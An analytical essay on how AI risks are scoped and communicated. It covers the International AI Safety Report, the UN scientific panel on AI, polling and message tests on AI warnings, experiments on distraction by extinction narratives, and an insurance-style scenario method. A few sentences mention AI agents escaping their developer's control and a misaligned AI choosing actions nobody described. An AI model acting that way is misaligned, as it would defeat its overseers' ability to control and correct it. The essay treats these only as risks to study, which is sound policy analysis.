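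The writers had differing outlooks. They included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued that many smaller harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic of AI hype, was a senior adviser. Yet the second edition is narrower than the first, dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

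The remaining list is close to the standard one, with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also includes crime, unreliable systems, and risks to the labour market and human autonomy. Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new United Nations panel would cover the wider subjects. The text also cites the Bletchley Declaration for its focus on frontier AI. A varied team can therefore still produce a fairly narrow list if it starts from a narrow scope.

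The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts to serve on first global, independent scientific panel* reports that more than 2,600 people answered an open call. Their expertise covered subjects such as child development, public health and human rights as well as machine learning. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions, according to the United Nations.

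The panel's first report appeared on 1 July 2026. Its seven broad themes, listed in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), include the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy, and children's safety. This agenda is much wider than the standard threat scenarios, but a regulator cannot tell from its breadth which danger to test for first. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel documents scientific consensus and disagreement and does not prescribe policy.

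The UN panel is not a fully independent check on the *International AI Safety Report* either, because its members elected Bengio as co-chair, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel and the report divide the subject much as British officials did in 2023, but a scientific body is now dedicated to AI's wider effects.

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 also changed the emphasis, making safe and trusted AI one of seven themes, whereas safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He called for responsible openness of models and fair access to data and computing power. He also endorsed model evaluations and dangerous-capability thresholds, so he was adding to the Bletchley agenda,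 not rejecting it.

On this view, people can also lose out if they lack access to AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A rule that makes advanced models harder to obtain harms those regions, and the Bletchley framing gave that harm little weight. Open models can reduce it, but a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. A host minister's foreword, though, is evidence only of how India presented the subject, not of what other governments accepted.

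### What moves people and what worries them

Campaigners survey the public to find out which warnings work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed people four messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least, repeating this 15 times. Having to choose stops respondents from saying that everything is very important.

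Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did very well, and their results varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and ranked last or second-to-last among most groups.

These scores are relative, so they do not show that a message about jobs would get anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could pull down the average, as happened with mental health.

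Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy, campaigning and policy organisations and believe the danger of extinction is real. They recommend mobilising people around jobs and children to create demand for policies that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Political coalitions often work this way, but the policies people demand for those reasons may not reduce catastrophic risks. A law that protects children from chatbots could easily do nothing about pathogens or about AI agents that escape their developer's control.

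Warnings of extinction from AI do not move people to act, but many people worry about losing control of AI, which humanity could survive. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control. In their survey of roughly 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. So people worry about loss of control about as much as job loss. Respondents also ranked AI itself well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

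Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not compare them.

None of this shows which dangers are likely. A parent may know more than a virologist about how a chatbot affects a teenager, but probably can't judge whether a model would help someone make a virus. The virologist has no special authority to say which harm a government should put first. Job loss makes a better slogan than a biological threat, but that doesn't make the biological threat less probable or job loss a catastrophe.

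### Do stories of extinction distract people?

Critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 individuals, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome was.

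Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. Only one result fit the critics' theory. In the second experiment, people rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

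This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job loss. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and almost none about institutions. A person can rate every risk as very worrying, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

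Testing the institutional claim would require tracking budgets, staff and legislative time before and after a threat scenario became prominent. Developers' declining disclosure about bias is inconclusive, but it is closer to this kind of evidence than a survey is.

### Looking for scenarios nobody has listed

A panel asked to rate 24 dangers cannot identify dangers missing from the list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to look for them. They base it on an American terrorism-insurance programme that sends insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. For AI, an agency would commission similar stories, each with a definite chain of events and at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely the events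 in each story were and how much damage they would do. The agency would publish the results and repeat the process with a new story.

Their mathematical argument is simple at its core. If scenario $k$ happens on average $\lambda_k$ times a year and causes an average loss of $\xi_k$, its expected cost is $\lambda_k \xi_k$ a year. Suppose an analyst who doesn't write scenarios has only a probability $\pi_k$ of thinking of it. Across all such scenarios, the analyst's average error is

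$$\sum_k (\pi_k - 1)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

This is negative whenever the analyst might miss something, so the analyst underestimates the total risk. For example, a disaster that happens once in 200 years and costs $50 billion has an expected cost of $250 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of it will count $50 million of that on average and miss the other $200 million.

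The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average, but nobody can check their estimates against an event that has never occurred. If they consistently exaggerate, adding scenarios will increase the error in the total. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that a frightening story can still receive a probability close to zero. Assessments of the biological threat had no such separation in 2023 and 2024, when one consultancy, Gryphon, both advised senators and helped to run most of the public trials.

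Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats disasters as independent, although a failed power grid could bring down transport and financial markets too. They add that writers may prefer dramatic or familiar stories, that attackers could learn from published scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might choose actions that nobody had described. They warn against imposing the harshest rules just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

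The method also works better for harms that are easy to price. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a damaged port, but they would struggle to put a value on a population's gradual loss of influence over its government. The paper's examples are attacks on infrastructure and energy systems, biological weapons and military escalation, most of which were already on the standard list. The agency would need a different group of writers to find other kinds of scenarios. A benefits adviser or a union negotiator might describe a chain of events that no AI researcher had considered, and the underwriters could assess it as they would a story about a pathogen.
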